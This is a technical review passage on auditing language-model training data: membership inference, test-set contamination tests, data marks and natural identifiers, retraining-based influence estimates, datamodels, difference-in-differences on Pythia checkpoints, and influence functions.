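Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, used a larger sample and several reference models. They repeated the 50-billion-token final stage of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, an open model whose data order is public. They paired documents by source, length and difficulty, then inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random, into the training data. The main results come from 4,832 pairs of documents new to the model, with the chosen document inserted once. The ideal reference was the developer's own run, which used the same data except at the replaced positions.

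The last column of the table gives the number of matched pairs needed to detect training on a whole collection with 80% power at the 0.05 level.

| Reference model | AUC | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| None (loss only) | 0.519 | – |
| Published checkpoint from before the final stage | 0.603 | 87 |
| Model retrained on the official data in another order | 0.745 | 14 |
| The same run without the inserted documents | 0.767 | 13 |

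The retrained reference was almost as good as the ideal one, so the auditor doesn't need to reproduce the exact data order. But this reference used the developer's own mixture of data, which an outsider would have to guess for most commercial models.

Even with the ideal reference, the score is rarely enough to decide whether a single document was a member. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it detected 3.8% of the members. If one document in 20 were a member, only 17% of the alarms would be correct. Scaling each score by its estimated noise raised the detection rate to 8.8%. With a separate threshold for each source, the unscaled score detected 52% of member posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange but only 5.5% of member scientific papers from arXiv.

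Repetition makes detection much easier. The same score detected 41% of arXiv papers that the researchers had inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times. These figures are rough because the thresholds came from only about 100 non-members at each level. Further training with the official recipe for turning OLMo into a chat model lowered the AUC for documents inserted once from 0.767 to 0.697.

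Someone can also manipulate membership scores by planting text in the training data to make a test give the wrong answer. Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Really is a Member?* that a test's accuracy on clean data trades off against its resistance to such poisoning.

### Why collections are easier to test, and riskier

A score that is nearly useless for one document can give strong evidence about thousands. If members' and non-members' scores are normally distributed with the same variance, the gap between their averages, in standard deviations, is

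$$d = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. An AUC of 0.52 corresponds to a gap of only about 0.07. With $n$ independent documents on each side, the test statistic is on average

$$z = d\sqrt{n/2}$$

For 5,000 suspect documents and 5,000 held-out ones, $z$ is about 3.5 and the one-sided p-value is about 0.0002.

Dataset inference, which Maini and colleagues extended to language models in 2024, tests whether a model was trained on a given set of documents. The auditor computes many membership scores for each document, learns how to weight them, and tests whether the suspect documents score higher than documents that the developer can't have used. The p-value is valid only if the two sets' scores would be exchangeable for a model trained on neither set.

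A difference in date or style can produce the same result. If the suspect articles are from 2022 and the held-out ones from 2025, and the change in style shifts the scores by 0.07 standard deviations, $z$ is again about 3.5 even though the model was trained on neither set. With 50,000 documents on each side, $z$ would be about 11, so collecting more documents makes a false accusation more convincing.

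This risk remains even with a good reference model. In the OLMo experiment, 90% of the inserted text came from arXiv, and training on it also raised the probabilities of arXiv papers that the researchers had left out. This increase was nearly twice as large as the extra effect of training on a paper itself. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 unseen arXiv papers with unseen StackExchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials.

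An auditor can run a blind classifier to check whether the two sets differ as texts, but this check can miss small differences. The blind classifiers in CheckMIABench had standard errors of about 0.013, so a check of that size could miss a difference with an AUC of 0.52. If that difference carried over to the membership score, it would be enough to produce the false result above. To rule out such a difference, the auditor would need an equivalence test with a margin far below 0.02, which takes many more documents than the audit itself.

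#### Can such a test prove training?

Zhang, Das and colleagues, who proposed attaching random numbers to news articles, argue that membership inference of this kind can't prove that a model was trained on a document, because its false alarm rate is unknown. Like newer documents, an author's unpublished drafts are an unsuitable comparison. They have the right style, but the author chose not to publish them, so they may differ from the published work in other ways. Readers also quote and discuss published work, but not private drafts. Mangaokar and colleagues note that if online discussions of a text remain in the training data, a test may flag the text even though the developer removed it.

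One reply is to create a better comparison set. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026), a preprint on detecting contaminated test sets, considers three ways to do this. The only exact method is to divide a pool of documents at random before training and withhold one half. A publisher could approximate this by preparing two comparable articles each time and tossing a coin to decide which to publish, but it would have to leave half its articles unpublished. The second method is to commission new documents that resemble the originals. Researchers did this for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by having people write new problems that matched the originals in difficulty and number of steps. The third is to use documents that the developer held out of the training data, if it has released them.

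Another reply is to generate the comparison set. A 2025 method by Zhao and colleagues trains a model to write documents like the suspect ones, then adjusts for the remaining differences. Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026) object in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* that this is expensive and still leaves some difference between real and synthetic documents.

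Despite these replies, the objection still applies to a comparison with whatever newer documents the auditor can find. It is much weaker when something about the suspect documents was random and the auditor knows its distribution. The next three tests rely on such randomness.

### Tests with a known null distribution

| Source of randomness | Needed before publication | Needed for the audit |
|---|---|---|
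| Order of a test set | Shuffle the examples and publish them in that order | Log-probabilities |
| Marks placed by the owner | Choose marks at random, insert some and keep the others secret | Text, if the model reproduces the marks |
| Natural identifiers | Nothing, but the documents must contain random strings of a known format | Log-probabilities |

#### The order of a test set

Benchmark contamination occurs when a developer trains a model on a public test set, so that the model's score on that test overstates its ability. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) detects contamination from the order of the examples. If the publisher shuffled the examples before release, a model that never trained on the file should not systematically assign a higher probability to the published order than to other orders.

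The auditor joins the examples in their published order into one long text, computes the model's log-probability for it, and does the same for many shuffled versions. The rank of the published order gives an exact p-value, but very small p-values need too much computation because they require many shuffles and the model must process the whole file again for each one. The published order must also score higher than nearly all the shuffled versions, and the model may assign high probability to some of those for other reasons, such as similar questions being placed together.

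Oren and colleagues therefore also divide the file into shards, which are blocks of neighbouring examples. Within each shard $i$, they compare the published order with the average of the shuffled ones:

$$s_i = \log p(\text{published order}) - \text{average of } \log p(\text{shuffled order})$$

If the model is independent of the order, each $s_i$ is zero on average, and a one-sided t-test checks this across the shards. Suppose the $s_i$ from 50 shards have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 2.0. Then $t = 0.8/(2.0/\sqrt{50}) \approx 2.8$ and the p-value is about 0.003. The test can produce very small p-values without more shuffles, but they are approximate because the t-test assumes that the mean over the shards is close to normally distributed.

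To measure the test's power, the researchers trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text and ten test sets, most with about 1,000 examples. The sharded test missed all three sets inserted once, with p-values from 0.16 to 0.48. For the seven sets inserted at least ten times, every p-value was below $10^{-10}$. In a further experiment, the test detected some sets at two copies, and the researchers put the detection threshold at around four copies.

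Oren and colleagues then tested four public models on eight benchmarks. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral 7B on a set of science questions. Multiplying it by 31, the number of tests reported for these models, gives about 0.03, and they do not treat the result as proof. If a benchmark's publishers had not shuffled it, a model might prefer the published order without having trained on it, so they also tested a model trained only on medical papers. They excluded 14 of MMLU's 57 files because models that couldn't have trained on those files also seemed to prefer the published order.

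The test detects training on the file in its published order. As Braun points out, it can't detect a model that learned the questions from paraphrases, in another format or one at a time. It also fails if the developer shuffles the examples before training.

#### Marks placed by the owner

Owners can put random marks in their documents before publishing them. The mark in *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2026) is a pair of strings, a cue and a reply, made of invisible Unicode characters. During the audit, the owner sends the model only the cue and checks whether it produces the reply. The owner then ranks the result for the real mark against results for marks that were never published.

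In experiments on fine-tuned models, the method detected 96.7% of uses with no false positives. The guarantee on the false alarm rate comes from the ranking, not from these experiments. With 40 marked documents, or 4% of the fine-tuning data, the models reproduced the replies at a rate of more than 28% per document. Detection may be harder after pretraining because a few marked documents would be a far smaller share of the data. The marks survive standard text processing, according to the paper, but a developer who knew about them could remove them by deleting all invisible characters.

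Huang (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Detection of Unauthorized Data Use in Authentication and Machine Learning Systems*, gives a bound on false alarms for audits that use marked data. The bound holds no matter when the data owner stops querying the model. The dissertation also describes how developers could clean marked data so that the audit is more likely to miss it.

Detecting a mark shows that the model learned from text that contained it, but doesn't prove that the developer took that text from the owner's site. Someone may have copied a marked article to another site.

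#### Natural identifiers

Some documents already contain random strings, such as cryptographic hashes (fixed-length codes that a program calculates from a file), shortened web addresses and cryptocurrency wallet addresses. Rossi and colleagues use these strings, which they call natural identifiers. Because their formats are known, an auditor can generate as many new strings of the same kind as needed, even long after a document is published.

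For each real identifier, Rossi and colleagues generated 127 new ones. They used a classifier to combine several membership scores, then ranked the real identifier among the 128. If the model never trained on the real identifiers, each is equally likely to take any rank. Suppose 100 real identifiers rank on average 40% of the way down from the top, instead of the expected 50%. A uniform variable between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of 0.289, so the average of 100 has a standard error of 0.029 and $z$ is about 3.5. The researchers instead used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which can detect any departure from uniform ranks.

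With 100 identifiers per dataset, the test gave a p-value below 0.01 for all 31 combinations of a model and data it had trained on. In seven tests on data outside the training set, no p-value was below 0.01. Seven tests without a false positive are compatible with a false positive rate of up to 35%, so the case for the test depends on how the comparison strings are generated. When Rossi and colleagues deliberately generated strings that didn't match the real ones, they got false positives, which even a capitalization mistake can cause.

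The p-values are also slightly approximate. The researchers trained the classifier on some of the identifiers, ranked the others, and rotated the groups until every identifier had a rank. Each identifier therefore influenced the ranks of others, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test assumes that the ranks are independent. An auditor could avoid this problem by picking a random string from each set of 128, treating it as the real one, and repeating the whole procedure many times to build the null distribution.

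An auditor should also choose identifiers that appear only in the suspect documents, because the hash of a popular file may occur on thousands of websites. Most novels contain no identifiers. For the maths problems in GSM8K, Rossi and colleagues replaced the numbers in each problem with new, consistent ones and used the altered problems as the comparison set. After they fine-tuned a small model on 100 original problems, the p-value was $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$. This null distribution is less secure than the one for hashes because people chose the original numbers, and a model might assign them higher probability than random ones even if it had never seen the problems.

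### Combining passages, documents and collections

A rights holder often wants both a verdict on a whole collection and a list of the documents most likely to be members. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, provide both for documents without marks. The document scores take four steps:

1. Divide each document into chunks, compute several membership scores for each chunk and combine them with weights learned from documents whose status is known.
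2. Rank each chunk's combined score among chunks from known non-members. This gives a p-value $p_j$ for chunk $j$.
3. Combine the p-values of the document's $J$ chunks into one score:

$$T = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \cot(\pi p_j)$$

4. Rank $T$ among the scores of other documents known to be non-members. This gives the document's p-value.

The cotangent is very large when $p_j$ is close to 0, and it is zero at 0.5. Suppose one of eight chunks has a p-value of 0.001 and the other seven have 0.5. The strong chunk contributes about 318, so $T$ is about 40. If the chunks were independent, $T$ would have a standard Cauchy distribution under the null hypothesis, and the document's p-value would be about 0.008. The plain average of the eight p-values is 0.44, which would hide the strong chunk. Chunks from one document are usually dependent, so the framework uses the ranking in step 4 instead of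 the Cauchy distribution. A weakness of the score is that a chunk with a p-value of 0.999 contributes −318 and would cancel the strong one.

For the collection, a permutation test compares the suspect documents' scores with those of the non-members. The test statistic is twice the average distance between scores from different groups, minus the average distances within each group. For the list, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure selects documents by their p-values. The p-values are dependent because they all use the same comparison documents. Niu and colleagues prove that the expected share of false accusations is still below the chosen limit if the non-members among the suspect documents are exchangeable with the comparison documents.

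On scientific papers and Pythia 6.9B, the method identified 15.6% of members at a false alarm rate of 1%, compared with 7.4% when the researchers averaged the chunk scores. With collections of 100 papers, half of them members, the collection test rejected the null hypothesis almost every time, but the list contained fewer than a tenth of the members when false accusations were limited to 10%. Fine-tuning data was easier to identify. For a Llama model fine-tuned on two passes through a set of medical questions, the list contained about 75% of the members when they made up half the collection.

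The combined score had an AUC of 0.755 on the scientific papers, compared with 0.534 for perplexity alone. Part of this gain could come from differences between the member and non-member texts, because the weights in step 1 are fitted to labelled examples of both. A blind classifier trained on the same labels would help show how much. This concern is stronger for another of the paper's case studies, which treats books published by 2021 as members and books from 2023 as non-members.

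The collection test also rejects for any difference in the distribution of scores, even if the suspect documents look less like members than the comparison documents do. An auditor should therefore check the direction of the difference before accusing anyone.

In most of the experiments, the share of false accusations stayed below 10%. But for the scientific papers, the unseen suspect documents and the comparison documents both came from data the developer had held out, so they were exchangeable by design, which a real publisher's archive would not be. When the medical comparison set had too many long answers, the share of false accusations exceeded 10% in collections where a tenth of the records had been used in training.

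Niu and colleagues also prove that a departure from exchangeability of size $\delta$ adds at most $\delta$ to the false alarm rate. This bound weakens as the number of documents grows, because $\delta$ measures the difference between the joint distributions of all the scores. With 5,000 independent documents on each side and a difference in style of 0.07 standard deviations, $\delta$ is about 0.92. At a significance level of 0.05, the bound then allows a false alarm rate of 97%, and a one-sided test of the averages would come very close to that.

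## Measuring the effect of training data by retraining

Proving that a model was trained on certain documents doesn't show that they changed its behaviour. Suppose a model refuses too many medical questions, and its developer wants to know how much of this comes from a set of forum posts in the training data. The developer can measure this directly by retraining the model without the posts and comparing the refusal rates. Retraining requires the training data and a lot of computing, so most published experiments use small models.

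### Defining the effect

The starting weights and the order of the data depend on the random seed, so two models trained on the same data with different seeds behave somewhat differently. This variation is known as seed noise. The estimand is therefore an average over seeds. If $f(D, s)$ is the refusal rate of a model trained on data $D$ with seed $s$, the influence of a set of posts $S$ is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_s[f(D, s)] - \mathbb{E}_s[f(D \setminus S, s)]$$

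where $D \setminus S$ is the data without the posts. If models trained with the posts refuse 12% of medical questions on average and models trained without them refuse 11%, $\Delta$ is 0.01.

An auditor can remove the posts, replace them or reweight them. Removing them makes the training set smaller, so a model that makes the same number of passes through the data takes fewer training steps. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, removed up to a quarter of a collection of Wikipedia text and caution that the changes they measured relative to the full data include the effect of shorter training. Comparing the effects of removing two sets of the same size avoids this problem. Replacing the posts with other text keeps the length of training fixed, but the result depends on the replacement. Reweighting keeps the posts but changes how much they count during training.

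These interventions can give different answers even without estimation error. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, using an image classifier simple enough to compute the effects accurately. The ranking of the most influential training images changed depending on whether they removed or reweighted images, and on how they measured the same prediction. Two methods can therefore disagree about which documents mattered most without either being wrong. The auditor should state the outcome, the intervention and the training procedure before comparing methods.

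The average over seeds may not describe any particular model. If the posts raise the refusal rate by 3 points with half of the seeds and lower it by 3 points with the other half, $\Delta$ is zero although the posts affected every model. A complaint about a deployed model concerns only one seed. If the developer can reproduce that training run exactly, it can repeat the run without the posts and measure the effect in that model. But removing almost any other set of documents might have changed the refusal rate by as much. To check this, the developer would have to repeat the run several times, each time removing a different random set of the same size.

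### How seed noise sets the cost

Suppose the refusal rate has a standard deviation of 0.05 between seeds, and the developer wants to detect an effect of 0.01 with a power of 0.8 at a level of 0.05. With separate seeds for the two arms (the models trained with the posts and those trained without them), the usual sample-size formula gives

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 7.85 \times 0.05^2}{0.01^2} \approx 390$$

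training runs per arm, or about 780 models in all. Asking each model more questions doesn't help once its refusal rate is known accurately, because each training run counts as one observation.

The developer can reduce the cost by using every seed in both arms and analysing the differences within pairs. If the two outcomes in a pair have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their difference is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, so the number of pairs needed is

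$$n_{\text{pairs}} = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{\Delta^2}$$

With $\rho = 0.9$, this is about 40 pairs, or 80 models.

A high correlation requires the two runs in a pair to share as much as possible. In the LoRIF experiments with single examples, both runs had the same starting weights and data order. The researchers let the removed example's batch (the group of examples used for one training step) shrink from eight to seven, because filling the gap with the next example would have changed every later batch.

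Sharing seeds doesn't guarantee a high correlation. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained 32 small GPT-2 models from scratch, using eight seeds in each of four conditions. In three of the conditions, they replaced one row of text in one batch of 256 rows. Models with the same seed were bit-for-bit identical until that step. By the end of training, the distance between the weights of a changed model and those of the unchanged model with the same seed was 44% of the distance between models with different seeds.

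The main outcome was the loss barrier, which measures how much worse a model predicts text when its weights are a blend of two models' weights. It was calculated between each changed model and its twin, then compared across conditions. The reported standard deviations imply a within-seed correlation of only about 0.07. At that correlation, the refusal example would need about 365 pairs, only slightly fewer than the 390 runs per arm needed without pairing. The correlation may be higher for other outcomes, so the developer should estimate it in a pilot before relying on pairing.

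### Leaving out one example

Leave-one-out retraining measures the influence of a single training example. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (Karthikeyan and Søgaard, 2021) illustrates it with four chairs that weigh 3, 8.5, 9 and 9.5 kg and are 60, 85, 90 and 95 cm tall. A straight line fitted to all four predicts that a 10 kg chair is about 95 cm tall. Without the smallest chair, the prediction is 100 cm, so that chair's influence is about −5 cm. Because fitting a line involves no randomness, one refit gives the exact influence.

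In neural networks, a training example's measured influence can depend heavily on the starting weights. Karthikeyan and Søgaard trained small image classifiers on at most about 1,000 images, and measured each image's influence by retraining from the same starting weights without it. They repeated this with other starting weights. The two sets of influence scores had an average correlation of 0.043 for handwritten digits and 0.008 for handwritten letters, so an image that was influential in one model was little more likely than any other to be influential in the other.

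Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, treated the influence of each training image as a random quantity and tested whether its average differed from zero. For each image they removed, they compared 50 sets of weights trained with it and 50 trained without it, using the last five checkpoints from each of ten different starting weights. The average p-value was 0.331 for a training set of 150 images of digits and 0.692 for one of 500 colour photographs. When they kept the starting weights fixed and varied only the order of the data, the averages fell to 0.025 and 0.487. They concluded that noise mostly hides the influence of single examples, and that the starting weights contribute more of this noise than the data order.

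Their test probably exaggerates the problem in some cases. Exact p-values would average at most 0.5, so an average of 0.692 suggests the test is badly calibrated. The variance formula compares every model trained with an image to every model trained without it, regardless of which ones shared starting weights. A paired test could have detected smaller effects in the same runs. The formula also errs in the opposite direction by treating the 2,500 comparisons among these models as independent.

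#### The LoRIF experiment

Li, Le and colleagues averaged over enough paired seeds to produce a benchmark for methods that estimate influence without retraining. Their training data was 1,024 Wikipedia passages, from which they chose 50 at random for removal. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one GPT-2 model on all the passages and 50 more, each with a different one of the chosen passages left out, for a total of 2,550 runs. They then measured how much each removal changed the model's loss on 487 test passages and averaged the changes over the seeds.

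Averaged over test passages, the rank correlation between the 50 measured effects and the estimated effects was 0.397 for LoRIF, the paper's own method (95% interval 0.385 to 0.408), and 0.365 for LoGRA, an earlier method (0.353 to 0.377). The estimates therefore contain information about the effects of single examples, but the correlations are well below 1, either because the estimates get much of the order wrong or because the measured effects are still noisy.

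The intervals come from resampling the test passages, with the 50 removed passages and the 50 seeds held fixed. Removing a different set of 50 passages could shift both correlations outside these intervals. This affects the comparison between the methods less, because both were tested on the same removals.

Any remaining seed noise also limits how high the correlations can be. Splitting the seeds into two groups of 25 and correlating the average effects from each could measure this noise. If that correlation were 0.3, the average over all 50 seeds would have a reliability of $2 \times 0.3/(1 + 0.3) = 0.46$. Even a perfect estimate of the true effects would then correlate with the measured effects at only about $\sqrt{0.46} = 0.68$.

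#### An effect that fades

The influence of an example also depends on when the auditor measures it. Speck and Shepard inserted their text at step 200 of 9,536. Two of the inserted rows differed only in a passage of 194 tokens, so the researchers could test each passage on models that had seen it and on models that had seen the other one. Fifty steps after the insertion, models that had seen a passage predicted it better, by 0.039 nats per token for one passage and 0.044 for the other, and the direction was the same in all eight seeds. By the end of training, the differences were 0.010 and −0.009, and neither was significant.

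For the first passage, this is good evidence that the effect faded. The experiment had 80% power to detect a final difference of 0.025 nats, so it would almost certainly have detected one of 0.039 nats. For the second passage, the difference it could detect with 80% power was 0.079 nats. Even if the original effect of 0.044 nats had persisted in full, the experiment would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting it.

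At the end of training, models that had received an inserted row differed from their unchanged twins even on a passage they had never seen, by 0.052 nats in one case. An auditor who compared only changed models with their twins could have mistaken this general drift for an effect of training on a particular passage.

#### Many documents in one run

One pair of training runs can measure the average effect of thousands of documents if the outcome is how well a model predicts those documents. Banaei and colleagues did this with the 4,832 matched pairs of documents in their OLMo 2 experiment. Training on a document raised its log-probability by an average of 0.0221 nats per token relative to the partner they left out. The effect had a standard deviation of 0.0309 across pairs, so if the pairs are independent, the standard error of the average is about 0.0004.

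Seed noise was a minor problem. Two runs with different data orders gave log-probabilities that differed by 0.0001 nats on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0075 across documents. This noise accounted for about 12% of the variance of the effect. One reason it was small is that both runs continued from the same partly trained model, so they started with identical weights. This design can't measure how much each document changed another behaviour, such as refusals, because all the documents affected that behaviour at once.

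### Datamodels

A developer may want the separate effects of many documents on one behaviour. Retraining once for each document wastes information, because each run tells the developer about only one of them. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, instead vary all the training examples together:

1. Choose many random subsets of the training data, for example half of the examples each time.
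2. Train a model on each subset and record its output for the case of interest.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the output from which examples the subset contained:

$$\hat f(S') = \theta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{d} \theta_j\, \mathbf{1}[j \in S']$$

Here $S'$ is the subset, $d$ is the number of training examples, and $\mathbf{1}[j \in S']$ is 1 if the subset contains example $j$ and 0 otherwise. Each coefficient $\theta_j$ is estimated from all the models. If each example is included independently at random, $\theta_j$ approximates the average output of models trained with example $j$ minus the average output of those trained without it. The other examples and the seed vary at random in both groups, so their effects average out.

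Ilyas and colleagues applied this to CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs and 10,000 test photographs. They trained 300,000 classifiers on random halves of the training set, which took 17 seconds per classifier on one processor, and used the same classifiers for every test photograph. Their regression also penalised large coefficients, because they assumed that only a few training examples matter for any one prediction. The regression's predictions correlated above 0.99 with the average outputs of models trained on new random subsets.

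They also used the coefficients to choose which training photographs to remove. For half of the test photographs, removing fewer than 200 training photographs was enough to cause a misclassification. This is stronger evidence than the correlation, because the training subsets left after these removals are unlike the random subsets used to fit the regression.

*DsDm* (2024) notes that with unlimited retrained models, the regression would recover the best linear description. But retraining models takes a lot of compute. Speck and Shepard's runs took 9.8 hours each for a model with 124 million parameters, so 300,000 of them would take over 300 years one after another. A developer could reduce the compute needed by treating each data source as one item, which gives a regression with dozens of coefficients instead of millions.

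#### When effects don't add up

A linear regression predicts the effect of removing several documents by adding up their coefficients. This fails when documents can substitute for one another. Karthikeyan and Søgaard give the example of two similar points near a classifier's decision boundary. Removing either one changes almost nothing because the other holds the boundary in place, but removing both moves it.

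Suppose a model learns a fact if its training data contains at least one of two identical documents, and let the output be 1 if the model has learned the fact and 0 otherwise. Removing just one of the documents from the full data has no effect, so leave-one-out retraining would suggest that neither matters. When models are trained on random halves of the data, those trained on the first document always learn the fact, and those trained without it have a 50% chance of learning it from the second. The regression therefore gives each document a coefficient of 0.5. It correctly predicts that removing both documents lowers the output by 1, but wrongly predicts that removing one lowers it by 0.5.

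With ten copies, even the prediction for removing them all is wrong. A copy matters only in subsets that contain none of the other nine, which is one subset in 512, so each coefficient is about 0.002. The coefficients sum to a predicted drop of 0.02, but the real drop is 1. The developer should therefore group duplicates and treat each group as one item.

The coefficients also depend on the size of the subsets. If the subsets contain 90% of the data, each of the two identical documents has a coefficient of only 0.1. A coefficient measures a document's average effect on models trained on subsets of a given size, which may differ from the effect of removing the document from the full data.

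### Using checkpoints instead of retraining

An auditor can estimate one effect of training data without retraining, namely the change in how well a model predicts a document after training on it. This requires checkpoints saved during training, a record of when the model trained on each document, and comparable documents that it never trained on. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) estimates the effect with difference-in-differences, a method from economics.

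Let $Y_c(x; g)$ be the log-probability of document $x$ at checkpoint $c$ if the model trained on it at step $g$, and $Y_c(x; \infty)$ the log-probability if it never did. The estimand is the average difference for the documents that the model did train on at step $g$:

$$\tau_{g,c} = \mathbb{E}\left[Y_c(x; g) - Y_c(x; \infty)\right]$$

Nobody can observe the second term for these documents. The auditor estimates it by assuming that they would otherwise have improved as much as the untrained ones did. Suppose the average log-probabilities per token are:

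| | Checkpoint before step $g$ | Later checkpoint | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on at step $g$ | −3.00 | −2.80 | 0.20 |
| Never trained on | −3.02 | −2.95 | 0.07 |

The estimated effect is 0.20 − 0.07 = 0.13 nats per token, which means each token became about 14% more probable on average. The improvement on the trained documents alone would overstate the effect, because the model was getting better at predicting all text. Comparing the two groups only at the later checkpoint would give 0.15, which includes the 0.02 gap that existed before training on the documents.

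The method's main assumption, called parallel trends, is that without training on the documents at step $g$, the average log-probability of both groups would have changed by the same amount. The groups may start at different levels. But if the trained documents contained more computer code, and the model was improving faster on code, their average log-probability might have risen by 0.10 anyway, and the true effect would be only 0.10. Randomly assigning documents to the two groups makes parallel trends plausible. The auditor can also compare the groups' trends before step $g$, when training at that step could not yet have affected them.

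The method also assumes that training on the documents has no effect before it happens. This is true of the training step itself, but if the model has already learned a document from an earlier copy in the data, the estimate covers only the additional effect of the later copy.

The estimate also omits part of the documents' effect. Banaei and colleagues found that training on a scientific paper can improve a model's predictions of similar papers it never saw. If the untrained group contains such papers, difference-in-differences subtracts this shared improvement and measures only the memorisation of particular documents.

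#### Findings on Pythia

Lesci and colleagues applied the method to eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The developers published the models' training data in order, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The researchers used the versions trained on data without duplicates and analysed the first pass through that data, about 95,000 steps. They compared about 100 training sequences from each block of 1,000 steps with 2,000 sequences that the models had not trained on. Their confidence intervals account for the many combinations of block and checkpoint.

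The larger models memorised more text and retained it longer. In the smallest model, the researchers found no memorisation that lasted beyond the block in which it occurred. In the others, the average effect declined and then levelled off about 25,000 steps after training on the text. Each size was trained only once, so these comparisons don't account for variation between random seeds, but the pattern held broadly across the eight sizes.

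The immediate effect tended to be larger at higher learning rates, which make each update to the weights larger. But by the end of the first pass, the models had retained the most recent text best, and many earlier blocks no longer had a significant effect. Lesci and colleagues suggest that large updates early in training overwrite what the model has just learned. This fits the result for Speck and Shepard's first passage, which models learned at the peak learning rate and then lost. With only about 100 sequences per block, a small effect may remain without reaching significance. The palimpsestic test of model derivation detects such small effects by using far more examples.

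Memorisation patterns were similar across model sizes, and the 410-million-parameter model's results predicted much of the pattern in the 12-billion-parameter model. The two smallest models predicted it less well, perhaps because their training was unstable. A developer could therefore use a smaller model to estimate when in training a larger one will retain text, and schedule early in training any text that the larger model shouldn't memorise.

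Unlike datamodels, which describe an average over models trained in the same way, difference-in-differences describes the specific model the auditor examined. But it gives only the average effect of a group of documents, not the effect of each one, and it can't show how the group changed the model's answers to other questions. To find how the forum posts affected the refusal rate, the developer would still have to retrain the model or use an approximation.

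## Estimating the effect of training data without retraining

Most approximations calculate how a trained model's weights would have changed if one training example had counted slightly less. They use gradients instead of new training runs, so a developer can score every document in a large collection. Their errors are harder to judge than those of retraining, and checking them usually requires some retraining.

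### The influence function

Suppose training finds the weights $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $N$ examples, $L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ell_i(\theta)$. For a language model, $\ell_i$ is the negative log-probability of document $i$. Now reduce the weight of example $k$ by a fraction $\varepsilon$, so that $\varepsilon = 0$ keeps it in full and $\varepsilon = 1$ removes it. At the new minimum, the gradient of the changed loss is zero:

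$$\nabla L(\theta) - \frac{\varepsilon}{N} \nabla \ell_k(\theta) = 0$$

Differentiating with respect to $\varepsilon$ at $\varepsilon = 0$ gives

$$H \frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = \frac{1}{N} \nabla \ell_k(\hat\theta)$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $L$, which describes how the loss curves around the minimum. If $f$ is the output of interest, such as the log-probability of a refusal, the predicted change from removing example $k$ is

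$$f_{\text{without } k} - f_{\text{with } k} \approx \frac{1}{N}\, \nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \ell_k$$

The last factor, $\nabla \ell_k$, is the direction in which the weights move when the example is removed. The inverse Hessian determines how far they move. Where the loss curves four times as sharply, moving the weights increases the loss on the other examples more, so the weights move a quarter as far. The first factor, $\nabla f$, converts this movement into a change in the output.

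Adding a second copy of the example has the opposite effect to removing it, so the formula for adding a copy has a minus sign. The formula for influence as defined for retraining (the output with the data minus the output without it) also has a minus sign. Papers use both conventions. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) gives the formula for reducing an example's weight, while *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo et al., 2026) gives the one for increasing it. An auditor who confuses the two would blame refusals on the documents that made them rarer.

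The four chairs in the leave-one-out example weigh 3, 8.5, 9 and 9.5 kg. If the loss for each chair is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - x_i)^2$, the best $\theta$ is the mean, 7.5 kg, and $H = 1$. The formula predicts that removing the lightest chair raises the mean by (7.5 − 3)/4 = 1.125 kg. The true rise is 1.5 kg, so the prediction is off by 25%. With 1,000 chairs, the prediction for removing any one of them would be off by only 0.1%.

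To predict the effect of removing a set of documents, the auditor adds up their scores. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, justify this by treating the output as a function of all the examples' weights $w_i$ and expanding it around the full data, where every weight is 1:

$$f(w) \approx f(1, \dots, 1) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} (w_i - 1) \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}$$

Setting some weights to 0 subtracts one derivative for each removed example. The expansion has no terms for interactions between examples, and it becomes less accurate as the share of removed examples grows. The scores for the two lightest chairs add up to 0.875 kg, but the true rise from removing both is 1.75 kg. Like leave-one-out retraining, the scores can also miss the effect of removing duplicates together.

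The derivation also assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training reached it, which is unrealistic for neural networks. The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has $10^{18}$ entries, too many to invert directly. A common approximation, EK-FAC, treats each layer separately and builds that layer's part of the Hessian from much smaller matrices. Mlodozeniec and colleagues cite an application of influence functions to a language model with 52 billion parameters.

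### Cheaper and more exact versions

The gradient method that needs the least compute replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix. The score is then the dot product of two gradients, known as gradient similarity. Ignoring curvature in this way can reverse the ranking of two documents. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the loss has a curvature of 100 along the first and 1 along the second. The output's gradient is (1, 1), document A's is (10, 0) and document B's is (0, 2). Gradient similarity scores A at 10 and B at 2. Dividing each parameter's contribution by its curvature lowers A's score to 0.1 and leaves B's at 2.

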